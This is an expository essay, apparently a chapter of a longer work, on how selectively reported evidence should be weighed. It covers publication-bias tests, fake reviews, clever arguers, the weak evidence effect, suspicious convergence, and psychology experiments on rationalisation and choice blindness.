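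Schimmack later obtained Bem's data and examined them in a post on his blog, Replication Index, titled *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018). Eight of the ten tests were significant among the first 50 participants in each experiment, but none were among the next 50. Schimmack attributes this to Bem looking at early results, dropping experiments that began badly and continuing those that began with a lucky streak. Bem told a journalist that when an experiment was going nowhere, "I would abandon it and restart it with changes". Selecting which results to report, the subject of the next section, can thus begin long before anyone writes an article.

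Later experiments support this suspicion. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) repeated the curtain experiment with a method that 15 believers in such effects and 14 sceptics had helped to design. Participants were right 49.89 per cent of the time. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reported three more studies with 26,483 participants. The first did not reproduce Bem's effect but found weak evidence that people guess slightly worse than chance. The second was designed to test that finding and confirmed it, but the third and largest did not.

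Schimmack's other example was an article on the link between blood sugar and self-control. All nine of its studies had significant results, though four had fewer than 20 participants, and the index is above 99 per cent. A larger study by other researchers reproduced one of the nine results but failed to reproduce four others.

Implausibly many successful results are a reason to doubt a report, but only indirectly a reason to doubt its conclusion. Gregor Mendel's plant-breeding results matched his predictions so closely that people have argued about their authenticity since the early twentieth century, yet he was right about the basic laws of inheritance. Someone who discounts suspicious studies should usually return to what they believed before reading them. Lowering their confidence below that level requires a reason to think that researchers hide more failures when there is no effect. This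 is often the case, because a team studying a real effect has fewer failures to hide.

### Objections to these tests

Some critics doubt that the tests are useful. Etz (2014), in *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?*, argued that all researchers already know that journals favour positive results, so detecting this bias again has little point. This is reasonable for a whole field, but readers of a particular article still need to know how badly the bias affects it.

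Others question the mathematics. In *The TES Challenge to Greg Francis*, Morey (2015) complained that Ioannidis and Trikalinos assert their formula for the expected number of failures without explaining what it assumes. One easily missed assumption is that a team decides in advance how many studies to run. If the team instead stops at its first failure, every series contains exactly one failure, however long it is, and a long series will look too successful even though the team has hidden nothing.

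The original test also assumes that the studies measure roughly the same effect. If some effects are large and others small, the test can falsely indicate bias. Replication Index's *Power Failure* describes a correction that Stanley and colleagues proposed in 2021, and finds that it makes the test much less sensitive. In simulations where 80 per cent of the non-significant results were missing, the corrected test detected the bias in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for the incredibility index. The index is Schimmack's own, so the comparison is not neutral. But he also found that every test he tried usually fails to detect the bias when half of the non-significant results are missing. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a set of studies is complete.

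The sharpest criticism is that the critics also select their results. Francis published a series of critiques of single articles, which Simonsohn (2012), in *It Does Not Follow*, called "ironically biased by cherry picking". If someone tests a hundred honest articles with a threshold of 10 per cent, up to ten may fail by chance, and publishing only those failures would make their authors look guilty. A follow-up, *It really just does not follow, comments on Francis (2013)* (2013), argues that inventors of statistical tests should foresee such misuse and guard against it.

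Francis defends the method in *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias* as a check on whether the results in an article are consistent with one another. In response to the charge of cherry-picking, Replication Index's *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected* argues that choosing which critiques to publish distorts the impression of how common the problem is but does not change the calculation for any one article. Francis also examined the articles with several studies in *Psychological Science* from 2009 to 2012, and about 82 per cent of those he could test looked too successful, which is more than chance alone could explain.

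The same post describes a harder dispute to settle, over seven experiments that Ongchoco, Walter-Terrill and Scholl published in 2023. The experiments tested whether walking through a virtual doorway weakens the influence of a number people have just seen. The researchers had *preregistered* all seven, meaning they recorded their plans beforehand, and all seven succeeded. Francis put the probability of this at 1.1 per cent. The researchers answered that they had reported every preregistered study and had repeated one successfully with a larger sample.

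The 1.1 per cent should worry a reader more if hidden selection was already likely. Suppose selection would have made seven successes certain. A reader who initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance of selection should now think it 97 per cent likely, while one who trusts preregistration and started at 1 per cent should now be at about 48 per cent. Both have good reason to want someone else to repeat the experiments, but only the first can be nearly sure that selection occurred.

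### Do people discount perfect praise?

Online shoppers face the line-up problem whenever a product has nothing but five-star reviews. Bhui and Gershman, in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, model it by supposing that genuine ratings equal a product's true quality, from 1 to 5, while fake ones give five stars 80 per cent of the time and four stars otherwise. If all levels of quality are equally common and 10 per cent of products have fake reviews, a five-star rating has a 31 per cent chance of being fake and a four-star rating a 10 per cent chance. The expected quality is still higher with five stars, at 4.4 against 3.9. But if half of all products have fake reviews, the expected quality is 3.4 with five stars and 3.5 with four, so the lower rating indicates the better product. Both figures are above the average of 3 because in this model bad products are no more likely than good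 ones to have fake reviews. Bhui and Gershman note that the reversal would be stronger if bad products were more likely to have them.

In an experiment to test whether people reason like this, participants imagined shopping for earbuds on a site where the average rating was three stars. They saw that a pair had 20 reviews, and rated from −100 to +100 how much less or more likely they would be to buy it if most of the reviews gave three, four or five stars. They also estimated the chance that the reviews were fake or biased. Then they learned that the site's owner also made the earbuds, and answered again.

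Bhui and Gershman analysed the answers of 852 people. At first, each extra star raised the inclination to buy by about 29 points, but this fell to about 20 once the seller was also the maker. Each extra star also then raised suspicion by 13.5 percentage points instead of 9.8, and the people who became most suspicious of high ratings tended to discount them most.

Most participants therefore adjusted in the right direction, but few showed a reversal. Even when the seller was the maker, only 142 participants, or 16.7 per cent, ever responded less favourably to a higher rating than to a lower one. The others were not necessarily mistaken, since the model predicts a reversal only when fakes are very common, and the experiment did not tell people how common they were. The experiment also varied how high the ratings were, not how many reviewers agreed, so it did not test whether people would trust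 ten unanimous witnesses less than three.

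## Arguments collected after the conclusion was chosen

The shoppers in the earbud experiment knew that a seller might have faked the reviews. But someone can also mislead people without faking anything, by searching widely and reporting only what supports their conclusion.

### Three arguments out of twenty

Suppose twenty arguments bear on a conclusion. Each turns out to favour it with a probability of 0.5 if the conclusion is true and 0.3 if it is false, and the twenty are conditionally independent. An inquirer draws three at random, and all three are favourable. Their combined likelihood ratio is

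(0.5 / 0.3)³ ≈ 4.6,

which raises the probability of the conclusion from 50 to 82 per cent.

An advocate instead studies all twenty and presents three favourable ones. She can do this unless the twenty contain fewer than three. There is one way for none of them to be favourable, 20 ways for exactly one and 190 ways for exactly two, so the chance of fewer than three is

(1 + 20 + 190) × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.0002 if the conclusion is true, and

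0.7²⁰ + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ + 190 × 0.3² × 0.7¹⁸ ≈ 0.0355 if it is false.

The likelihood ratio of the advocate's three arguments is therefore 0.9998 / 0.9645, or about 1.04, which raises the probability of the conclusion only from 50 to 51 per cent. Her arguments may be the same ones the inquirer drew, but they carry less weight because she would almost certainly have found three whether or not the conclusion was true. The ratio rises to 1.5 if she searched ten arguments and 3.1 if she searched five, because a smaller pool gives her less choice.

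The same calculation applies to science when journals publish only successes. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, consider small studies that succeed 20 per cent of the time if a hypothesis is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. One such study, if successful, has a likelihood ratio of 4. If researchers ran five and readers learn only that at least one succeeded, the ratio is

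(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 3.0.

A hypothesis that started at 20 per cent then rises to 43 per cent instead of 50.

An advocate may also present every favourable argument she can find. If a listener knows this, each argument she does not present must have been unfavourable, and the ratio for k arguments is (0.5 / 0.3)ᵏ × (0.5 / 0.7)²⁰⁻ᵏ. These are the likelihood ratios in the three cases:

| Favourable arguments presented | Drawn at random | Chosen from twenty, with perhaps more in reserve | All that the twenty contained |
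|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.04 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 60 | 3.8 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 165 | 12 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 459 | 49 | 31 |

Of the twenty arguments, about ten should favour the conclusion if it is true, and about six if it is false. Finding eight favourable arguments is therefore almost neutral evidence. If a determined advocate can find only three, the conclusion is probably false.

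### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, described such an advocate in his 2007 essay *The Bottom Line*. Two sealed boxes are for sale, and one of them contains a diamond. The boxes have signs that are imperfect clues, such as a blue stamp, which is more likely to appear on a box with a diamond than on an empty one. A clever arguer offers to work for whichever owner bids more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper and fills the space above with every sign that favours box B.

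Yudkowsky argues that the reasons the arguer adds cannot make the written conclusion a better or worse guide to the diamond, because the conclusion was written first and depends on who paid the arguer more. A curious inquirer would list the signs on both boxes and then write down a probability, so different signs would have led to a different bottom line. Yudkowsky applies this mainly to people's own thinking. A driver who doesn't want to pay for new brakes can find reasons why the squealing is harmless, but the driver reached that conclusion by following a rule of never repairing anything expensive, and the driver's safety depends on that rule.

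A listener still has reason to consider what the arguer says, because the blue stamp is real and such stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds. In a companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky argues that the listener must consider both what the arguer reports and how the arguer chose it. He imagines a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had chosen in advance to report those three flips, the coin is 89 per cent likely to favour heads. If the speaker wanted to report three heads and picked them at random from all the heads, the figure is 59 per cent. If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the figure is 6 per cent.

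In the Monty Hall problem, too, the right choice depends on how the host decides which door to open. One of three doors on a game show has money behind it. A contestant picks a door, and the host opens another to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens another door with an empty room behind it, the contestant should switch to the remaining door. If the host would have opened that particular door whatever was behind it, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the one with the money, switching always loses.

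In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023), dkl9 objects that a convincing argument is hard to make, and usually harder for a false conclusion than for a true one, so an arguer who makes one has provided some evidence. The table supports this, because an advocate who can produce twelve favourable arguments out of twenty has a strong case even if she chose her side by tossing a coin. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about the bottom line, because the evidence comes from how well she defends the conclusion and not from the fact that she defends it.

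*Against the Bottom Line* makes a different objection, that people normally reach a conclusion by intuition and only then look for reasoning to support it. Bias enters when they check the reasoning, because they stop too early if they like the result and look for better arguments only on the side they favour. Much good work does start with intuition. Mathematicians, for example, often guess a theorem before they can prove it, and the guess does no harm if a failed proof would make them give it up.

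Yudkowsky also warns against using his argument to dismiss opponents. People who get angry at a contrary argument usually know their own side's best arguments already, so they have no reason to think the opponent is hiding a new one that would favour their side. He remarks in *The Bottom Line* that sunshine is still good evidence of daytime even when a very clever arguer mentions it.

### When the arguer stops talking

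The two right-hand columns of the table also show how a listener's confidence should change during a speech, if the advocate will present every favourable argument she has. After five arguments, the listener should be 57 per cent confident if the advocate is still talking, since she may have more, but only 8 per cent confident if she has finished. After ten, the figures are 92 and 85 per cent.

In the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, Yudkowsky described this pattern, in which a listener's confidence rises with each point and drops when the arguer says "Therefore". A reader asked how this fits the rule that people cannot expect evidence, on average, to move their beliefs in a known direction. It fits because the chance of a fall when the speech ends balances the rises. Silence is informative only if the arguer chose it. If lightning kills him before his first argument, as one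 commenter imagined, the listener should stay at 50 per cent confidence. A strict time limit also makes stopping less informative.

The strength of the arguments matters too. Someone who wants to persuade will usually offer the best argument available, so a weak one suggests there is nothing better. If a referee who knows a job applicant well praises only the applicant's handwriting, the employer has reason to doubt the applicant's other qualities.

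Weak evidence can have this effect even when nobody is trying to persuade. Chikina and Pegden imagine a village beside a forest that, according to legend, contains dozens of strange animals. Villagers look for the ones that interest them and put their successful photographs in a museum. An animal with twenty blurry photographs is less likely to exist than one with none, because many people were interested enough to look for it and none of them got a clear picture, whereas the animal with no photographs may have interested nobody.

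They prove that in their model this happens whenever people's interest varies enough. Suppose an attempt at weak evidence succeeds 20 per cent of the time if the animal exists and 5 per cent if it doesn't, while an attempt at strong evidence succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it exists and 1 per cent if it doesn't. Interest follows an exponential distribution, in which most animals attract little attention and a few attract a great deal. Each weak success then lowers the probability that the animal exists if the average number of attempts at strong evidence is above

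(0.2 − 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 3.5.

Chikina and Pegden give 3.7 because they wrote 0.4 instead of the second 0.2 in the denominator. Each blurry photograph nearly halves the odds if there are ten attempts of each kind on average, but doubles them if there is one. Small studies of a popular hypothesis may therefore count against it if a large study would have been cheap and nobody has published a successful one.

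### The weak evidence effect

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, found that weak favourable evidence often lowers people's confidence. One of their questions (Brown University, 2011) was how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Participants who first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit for such cars gave lower estimates than those who had not read about the bill, although other people judged the bill to be evidence in favour.

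The effect also appeared with real money. In two of the five experiments, people could take $10 or gamble on getting $30 if a predicted outcome happened, and weak evidence for the outcome made them less willing to gamble. One outcome was a Republican victory in the 2010 House elections, and the weak evidence was that one Republican candidate in a close race had won a newspaper's endorsement (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013).

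Fernbach and colleagues think weak evidence can undermine belief because people concentrate on the cause they have just read about and forget the others. Someone who reads about a $250 tax credit considers whether $250 would change many minds, and overlooks better batteries or more expensive petrol, which they might otherwise have thought of. According to the abstract quoted in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, the second experiment ruled out the more obvious explanation, that participants took the weak evidence to mean there was nothing stronger. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that medical professionals and students overlooked alternative causes when they reasoned from cause to effect, but not when they reasoned from effect to cause.

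One reader of the abstract suggested that the tax credit is also evidence of how little Congress was willing to do. That would have given participants who thought of it a good reason to lower their estimates. But that explanation could not account for why people thought milk in a refrigerator was less likely to spoil by a certain date when they learned that the power had been off for 30 minutes.

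*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested the explanation from omission in a game where it should apply. A judge decides whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. One contestant wins if the judge decides "longer", and the other wins if the judge decides "shorter". Both contestants can see all the sticks, but each may show the judge only one. Before playing the judge, 723 participants looked at an example set of sticks and predicted which stick each contestant would show.

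About two-thirds of the participants, 485, expected contestants to show the strongest evidence they had. When these participants saw weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", their confidence in that contestant's claim averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238 participants averaged 50.1. So the weak evidence lowered average confidence in the claim only among people who expected the contestant to choose the best stick.

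They were right to lower their confidence, and could have lowered it much further. If every length in whole inches is equally likely, and a stick chosen at random is 6 inches long, the chance that the average is above 5 is 54 per cent. If the contestant instead always shows the longest stick, and it is 6 inches long, none of the others can be longer, and the chance is 3 per cent.

Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups, so participants who expected strong evidence may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought. They also accept that other mechanisms can produce the effect. The two explanations probably apply to different situations. The stick game has no alternative causes for a judge to forget, and a question about milk has no advocate with something to hide. Only the inference from omission is a reason to lower one's confidence, because forgetting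 other causes is a mistake.

### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, came to think that his habit of relying on a single strong argument was a mistake, even though it may seem safer when weak arguments are so easy to collect. He found that his views on difficult questions changed whenever he met a new consideration. People whose opinions held up better seemed to rely on many weak, largely independent arguments.

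Sinick's example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises a person's expected earnings. He gives six weak arguments for it. Graduates in these subjects do earn more; well-paid jobs in finance and software require quantitative skills; the degree signals intelligence to employers; and its objective grading teaches students to test their beliefs. Conventional wisdom also supports the claim, and his friends, who enjoy disputing conventional wisdom, have never disputed it. Each argument has a plausible counterargument. But if each counterargument has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, independently of the others, all six counterarguments will succeed only 0.5⁶ of the time, or about 1.6 per cent. Since they are not fully independent, Sinick is only about 90 per cent confident in the claim.

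The 1.6 per cent would be an upper limit on doubt about the claim only if a single surviving argument were enough to establish it, and weak arguments are by definition not enough. Some of the six arguments also depend on others. Sinick says that conventional wisdom on this subject probably comes from the correlation with earnings, which is his first argument.

Sinick's critics focused on how arguments are selected. They argued that weak arguments for a favoured conclusion are easier to invent than rigorous ones, and that people surrounded by supporters of one party will hear many weak arguments for its policies and few against them. One critic thought that finding a weak argument depends more on whether a person believes the conclusion than on whether it is true. Sinick conceded much of this. In his own example of hidden dependence, an investor likes a company because its sector is growing,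 colleagues recommend it, the project looks good and talented people are joining, but a speculative bubble could explain all four observations.

He recommends looking for weak arguments on both sides, asking opponents for theirs, and using strong arguments as well. Another suggestion from the same discussion is to write down four to eight independent predictions of what the world would be like if the claim were true, and only then check them. This makes the investigator more like the inquirer who draws arguments at random, because failed predictions count too.

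*Swimming in Reasons* argues that people should be suspicious whenever they have "many reasons" that all point the same way. If each new reason were equally likely to be for or against, ten in a row would all be favourable only about one time in a thousand. But the essay also gives innocent explanations. The reasons may be many small pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, as past sunrises are for the Sun rising tomorrow. They may also all come from one fact, as when an employer has many reasons to reject an applicant who howls at the moon and smashes furniture.

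Readers pointed out that a long run of favourable reasons can also occur because the conclusion is true. If a conclusion has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each reason is favourable 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent when it is false, ten reasons will all be favourable about one time in twenty. An unbroken run is therefore less suspicious than the essay first implied, at least when the reasons are evidence for a fact. Choices between policies or cars usually involve some disadvantages, so an unbroken run in those cases is harder to explain without selective collection.

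### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis gives an example of a related warning sign. Oliver argues that giving money to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver tells her that giving to the opera is the best way to promote that too.

Something very good for one purpose may well be good for another, but it is seldom the best for both. People who run fast can usually throw far, but the fastest runner is unlikely to be the best thrower. Training for one may come at the expense of the other. Even without that trade-off, other factors affect throwing, and someone among all the slightly slower runners will probably do better on them. Lewis adds that it is less surprising for one option to be best at both when there are few options, when the two qualities are closely correlated, or when a few options are far better than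 the rest.

Suppose Eleanor thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the opera really is best for human welfare. If it is, Oliver will certainly tell her so. But because he loves opera, there is a 60 per cent chance that he would tell her so anyway. His claim then raises the probability only to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.6) ≈ 3.3 per cent.

If someone with no attachment to opera made the same claim, and would make it in only 2 per cent of the cases where it was false, the probability would rise to about 50 per cent.

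Lewis doesn't conclude that Eleanor should stop listening to Oliver, who may be biased and still be right. She may also be wrong about his bias, and he may know things she doesn't. If she accuses him of bias, he could accuse her in return, and neither could prove the accusation. Lewis's main examples come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Some members who already support a charity for animals or against poverty come to believe that the distant future matters most, and then conclude that the same charity is also the best one for the distant future. Lewis suspects he reasoned similarly about his decision to stay in medicine.

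One of Lewis's readers, the head of a charity, noted that conference organisers often ask people in such positions to make the best case for their own cause. Someone who argues that reducing poverty is also best for the future may be doing what the organisers asked, not stating a belief. Others questioned Lewis's example of veganism, whose supporters may call it the best diet for animals, the environment, health and taste. One reader recalled an argument that several of these advantages have the same cause. Animals use much of their food to move and stay alive, so raising them takes more land and water than growing plants to eat. This makes some of the convergence unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why vegan food would also taste best. Lewis accepted that convergence is less surprising for a broad class of diets than for one particular diet, but still found agreement on all four points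 suspicious.

Eleanor can also listen for whether Oliver sounds surprised. If he had discovered that the opera is best for human welfare, he should find that remarkable, so if he treats it as what anyone would expect, he probably hasn't compared the opera with many alternatives.

### Supporters who contradict one another

Several people may support the same conclusion for incompatible reasons. Freud's kettle borrower gave incompatible reasons himself, which showed that he was not reporting what he knew. When the reasons come from different people, each person may be sincere, and it is less clear whether their votes should be added together.

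Suppose thirty experts examine a painting. Ten call it a forgery because the pigment is modern, but think the signature is genuine. Another ten call it a forgery because the signature is false, but think the pigment is old. The last ten think the pigment is old and the signature is genuine. Twenty of the thirty therefore say the painting is a forgery. But twenty also say the pigment is old, and twenty say the signature is genuine.

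If the experts are good at recognising forgeries but bad at explaining how they do it, their verdicts are the evidence. If each expert is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and ten more call the painting a forgery than call it genuine, the likelihood ratio is (0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. Starting from even odds, the painting is then 98 per cent likely to be a forgery.

If the experts are instead good at judging pigments and signatures, and work out the verdict from these, their opinions on each question should be counted separately. With the same 60 per cent reliability and even starting odds on each question, the chance that the pigment is modern is only 1.7 per cent, and so is the chance that the signature is false. If there is no other sign of forgery, the chance that the painting is forged is then about 3.4 per cent. The same thirty opinions gave 98 per cent when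 the experts were assumed to be good at judging the verdict itself, so the result depends heavily on which kind of judgment they have got right in the past.

Votes can also be added when people disagree about something the conclusion doesn't depend on. Pharmacists who disagreed about what atoms ultimately are could still agree about what a drug does, because they would all rely on the same well-tested chemistry. Reasons that differ but don't conflict aren't a problem either. Some vegetarians care about animals and others about the climate, and neither group has to reject the other's reason.

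Two religions may both claim that a god exists, each relying on a scripture that the other considers false. At least one group was therefore convinced by a mistaken source, which shows that people can reach the conclusion without good evidence. One can still argue that both groups noticed something real and described it differently, but this argument relies on whatever led them to believe before they gave their reasons, which may be experience, upbringing or hope.

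### Tests for a fixed conclusion

A listener can rarely tell how an arguer reached a conclusion, and the arguer may not know either, because people often rationalize without noticing. Some questions still help.

The number of failed attempts is usually the most useful thing to know. If the advocate with three favourable arguments looked at five, and the other two were unfavourable, the likelihood ratio is 2.4. If she looked at twenty, and the other seventeen were unfavourable, it is 0.015. She presents the same three arguments in both cases, and may not mention the failures unless someone asks.

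It also matters whether the advocate specified her search beforehand. If she names three arguments before examining them and promises to report the results, she has given up the chance to report only the favourable ones. If all three turn out favourable, they keep their full ratio of 4.6, even if she badly wanted that result.

One can also check whether people change their minds when an argument fails. *Death by a Single Cut* proposes that people should be able to name the one fact that, if reversed, would change their minds. Someone who looked in the closet and saw no monkey would change his mind if he looked again and saw one. But readers replied that many well-supported beliefs don't depend on any one fact. Mathematicians have several different proofs that there are infinitely many primes, and would still believe it if one proof turned out to be wrong.

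A better test is whether confidence falls at all when arguments fail. Someone who starts at even odds and has four independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, should be 98.8 per cent confident. If one argument fails, confidence should drop to 96.4 per cent, which is a small change in percentage terms but cuts the odds from 81 to 1 to 27 to 1. If two more fail, it should drop to 75 per cent. Someone who remains as sure as before after all four fail was relying on something else.

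A final test is whether the same arguer could have defended the opposite conclusion equally well. In the model with twenty arguments, an advocate could almost always find three for either side, so three good arguments show little more than that she looked for them. If she does her best for both sides and finds twelve arguments for the conclusion and eight against it, the listener has seen all twenty, and the likelihood ratio is 31. Being able to argue both sides is a skill and not a sign of dishonesty, but it is a warning sign if her two cases are equally good. Researchers have used similar tests on the written reasoning of language models.

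Lewis suggests comparing groups of people who met the same considerations in a different order. If people who loved opera before they thought about human welfare usually favour the opera, and people who started with human welfare usually don't, then the starting point has influenced the conclusion of at least one group.

An arguer who expects such questions may try to look impartial. In *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018) asked 566 people to imagine being journalists who had interviewed 5, 10 or 15 people about climate change or a political candidate. All but one of the interviewees agreed, and the article had room for at most three of them. Most participants included the dissenter, and the proportion who did was about the same with 15 interviewees as with 5.

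Another 571 people then read such articles. They most often judged the journalist biased when the article quoted no dissenter and impartial when it quoted one. Yet an article that quotes one dissenter among three people misrepresents the fifteen interviews more than a unanimous one does. The fifteen people interviewed were 87 per cent confident on average, while the average for three people was 63 per cent with the dissenter and 93 per cent without. A reader who wants to know how the journalist chose the quotations has to ask how many people the journalist interviewed and what the others said.

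## How people produce reasons for a conclusion they already hold

Yudkowsky's clever arguer knew he was being paid to argue for his conclusion. Most people who defend a conclusion are sincere, but experiments since the 1970s suggest they are often wrong about which reasons, if any, led them to it.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. In a similar survey with four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to favour the one on the right.

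In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such tests, memorising a related pair doubled the proportion who gave the expected answer (here the brand Tide) from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could remember them. Their reasons may still have been partly right, since about half of those who said "Tide" would have said it anyway, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that the word pair may have been only one of several causes.

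Nisbett and Wilson (1977) think people usually explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause them, not by looking inward. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the effect. Students who had read the shorter version were then shown the description and asked to predict its effect, and their predictions were very close to what the first group had reported. If people's explanations of their own reactions match outsiders' guesses, a listener learns little from those explanations that they could not have guessed.

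*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the experiment that bears most directly on counting arguments. Students watched one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one and cold and rigid in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found all three irritating. The second group insisted that these three traits had made them dislike him, and denied that their dislike had affected how they judged the traits. Their three complaints seemed separate, but all came from a single impression that he was unfriendly.

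Critics have focused on the stocking study. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, points out that asking shoppers which of four identical pairs is best is an impossible question, and that it may be quite rational to give some answer and defend it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the shoppers failed to identify what caused their decision process, which is different from misreporting the process itself. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than their participants'.

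These objections weaken the stocking study as evidence about introspection. They matter less to a listener who wants to know whether the stated reasons explain the choice, because those reasons did not explain why the pair on the right was chosen so often. The objections also don't apply to the teacher study, because the students really could have liked or disliked the teacher's accent.

### Reasons for choosing the other face

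A manager who liked a job candidate in the first minute might have found as many good points in the runner-up. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this idea with photographs in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*.

Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for an explanation. Three times in each series, he used a card trick to hand over the face that the participant had rejected. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. The figure was no higher than 26 per cent even when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants did no better when the two faces looked very different. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice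 blindness*.

Most participants then explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down a few seconds earlier. Some explanations can only have been about the new photograph. For example, one person who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. A few explanations fitted only the original choice, as when a participant praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many would have fitted either face.

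Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap. They found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices. In this setting, people were therefore about as likely to give a confident, detailed explanation for a choice they had not made as for one they had. This means that confidence and detail had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that the reasons came before the choice.

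Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to say so. The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, choose one, and then sample what was supposedly the same one again while explaining the choice. The experimenters had secretly switched the contents of the jars. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

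People can also make the reverse mistake. In an experiment reported in *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants confidently rejected the face they wanted when they had reached it by the wrong movement. People seem to work out what they chose partly from what they did.

Convincing made-up reasons make truthful ones harder to recognise, but they do not show that most reasons are made up. The results of Johansson and colleagues therefore do not support the radical reading they mention, that made-up reasons are the norm and truthful ones need proof. Their participants were also choosing quickly between strangers' faces, and few people have firm reasons for such choices. Someone who decided to move abroad after a year's thought would presumably notice if they were told they had chosen to stay.

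### Judgments that outlast their reasons

Most people in the choice-blindness experiments gave some reason. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues looked for cases where people would run out of reasons but keep their conclusion. In 2000 they interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* lists the five tasks, which included judging a story about cannibalism, drinking juice into which the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and signing away one's soul.

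The best-known task was a story about an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception and had not been harmed emotionally. Many eventually said they could not explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as evidence that moral judgments come from intuition, with the reasons added later. The share of students who accepted the siblings' behaviour rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent by the end, so 68 per cent still condemned it.

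In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had never believed the story. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep the secret scored 83, but the claim that their relationship would not suffer scored only 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences only 20.

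They then repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the siblings' behaviour. Before hearing the counterargument, these 21 picked an average of two reasons from a list of five possible harms. Afterwards they picked an average of 0.28. None of them changed their verdict, and 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's standards they were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the behaviour would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed they should not have given up their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

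In a third study, Royzman and colleagues counted students as dumbfounded only if they condemned the siblings and had no reason left for doing so. Of 53 students, 14 both accepted that the siblings had done no harm and thought that breaking a moral rule is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had condemned the siblings. In interviews, two of the four revised one of their answers to remove the contradiction and a third said he had only been describing what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

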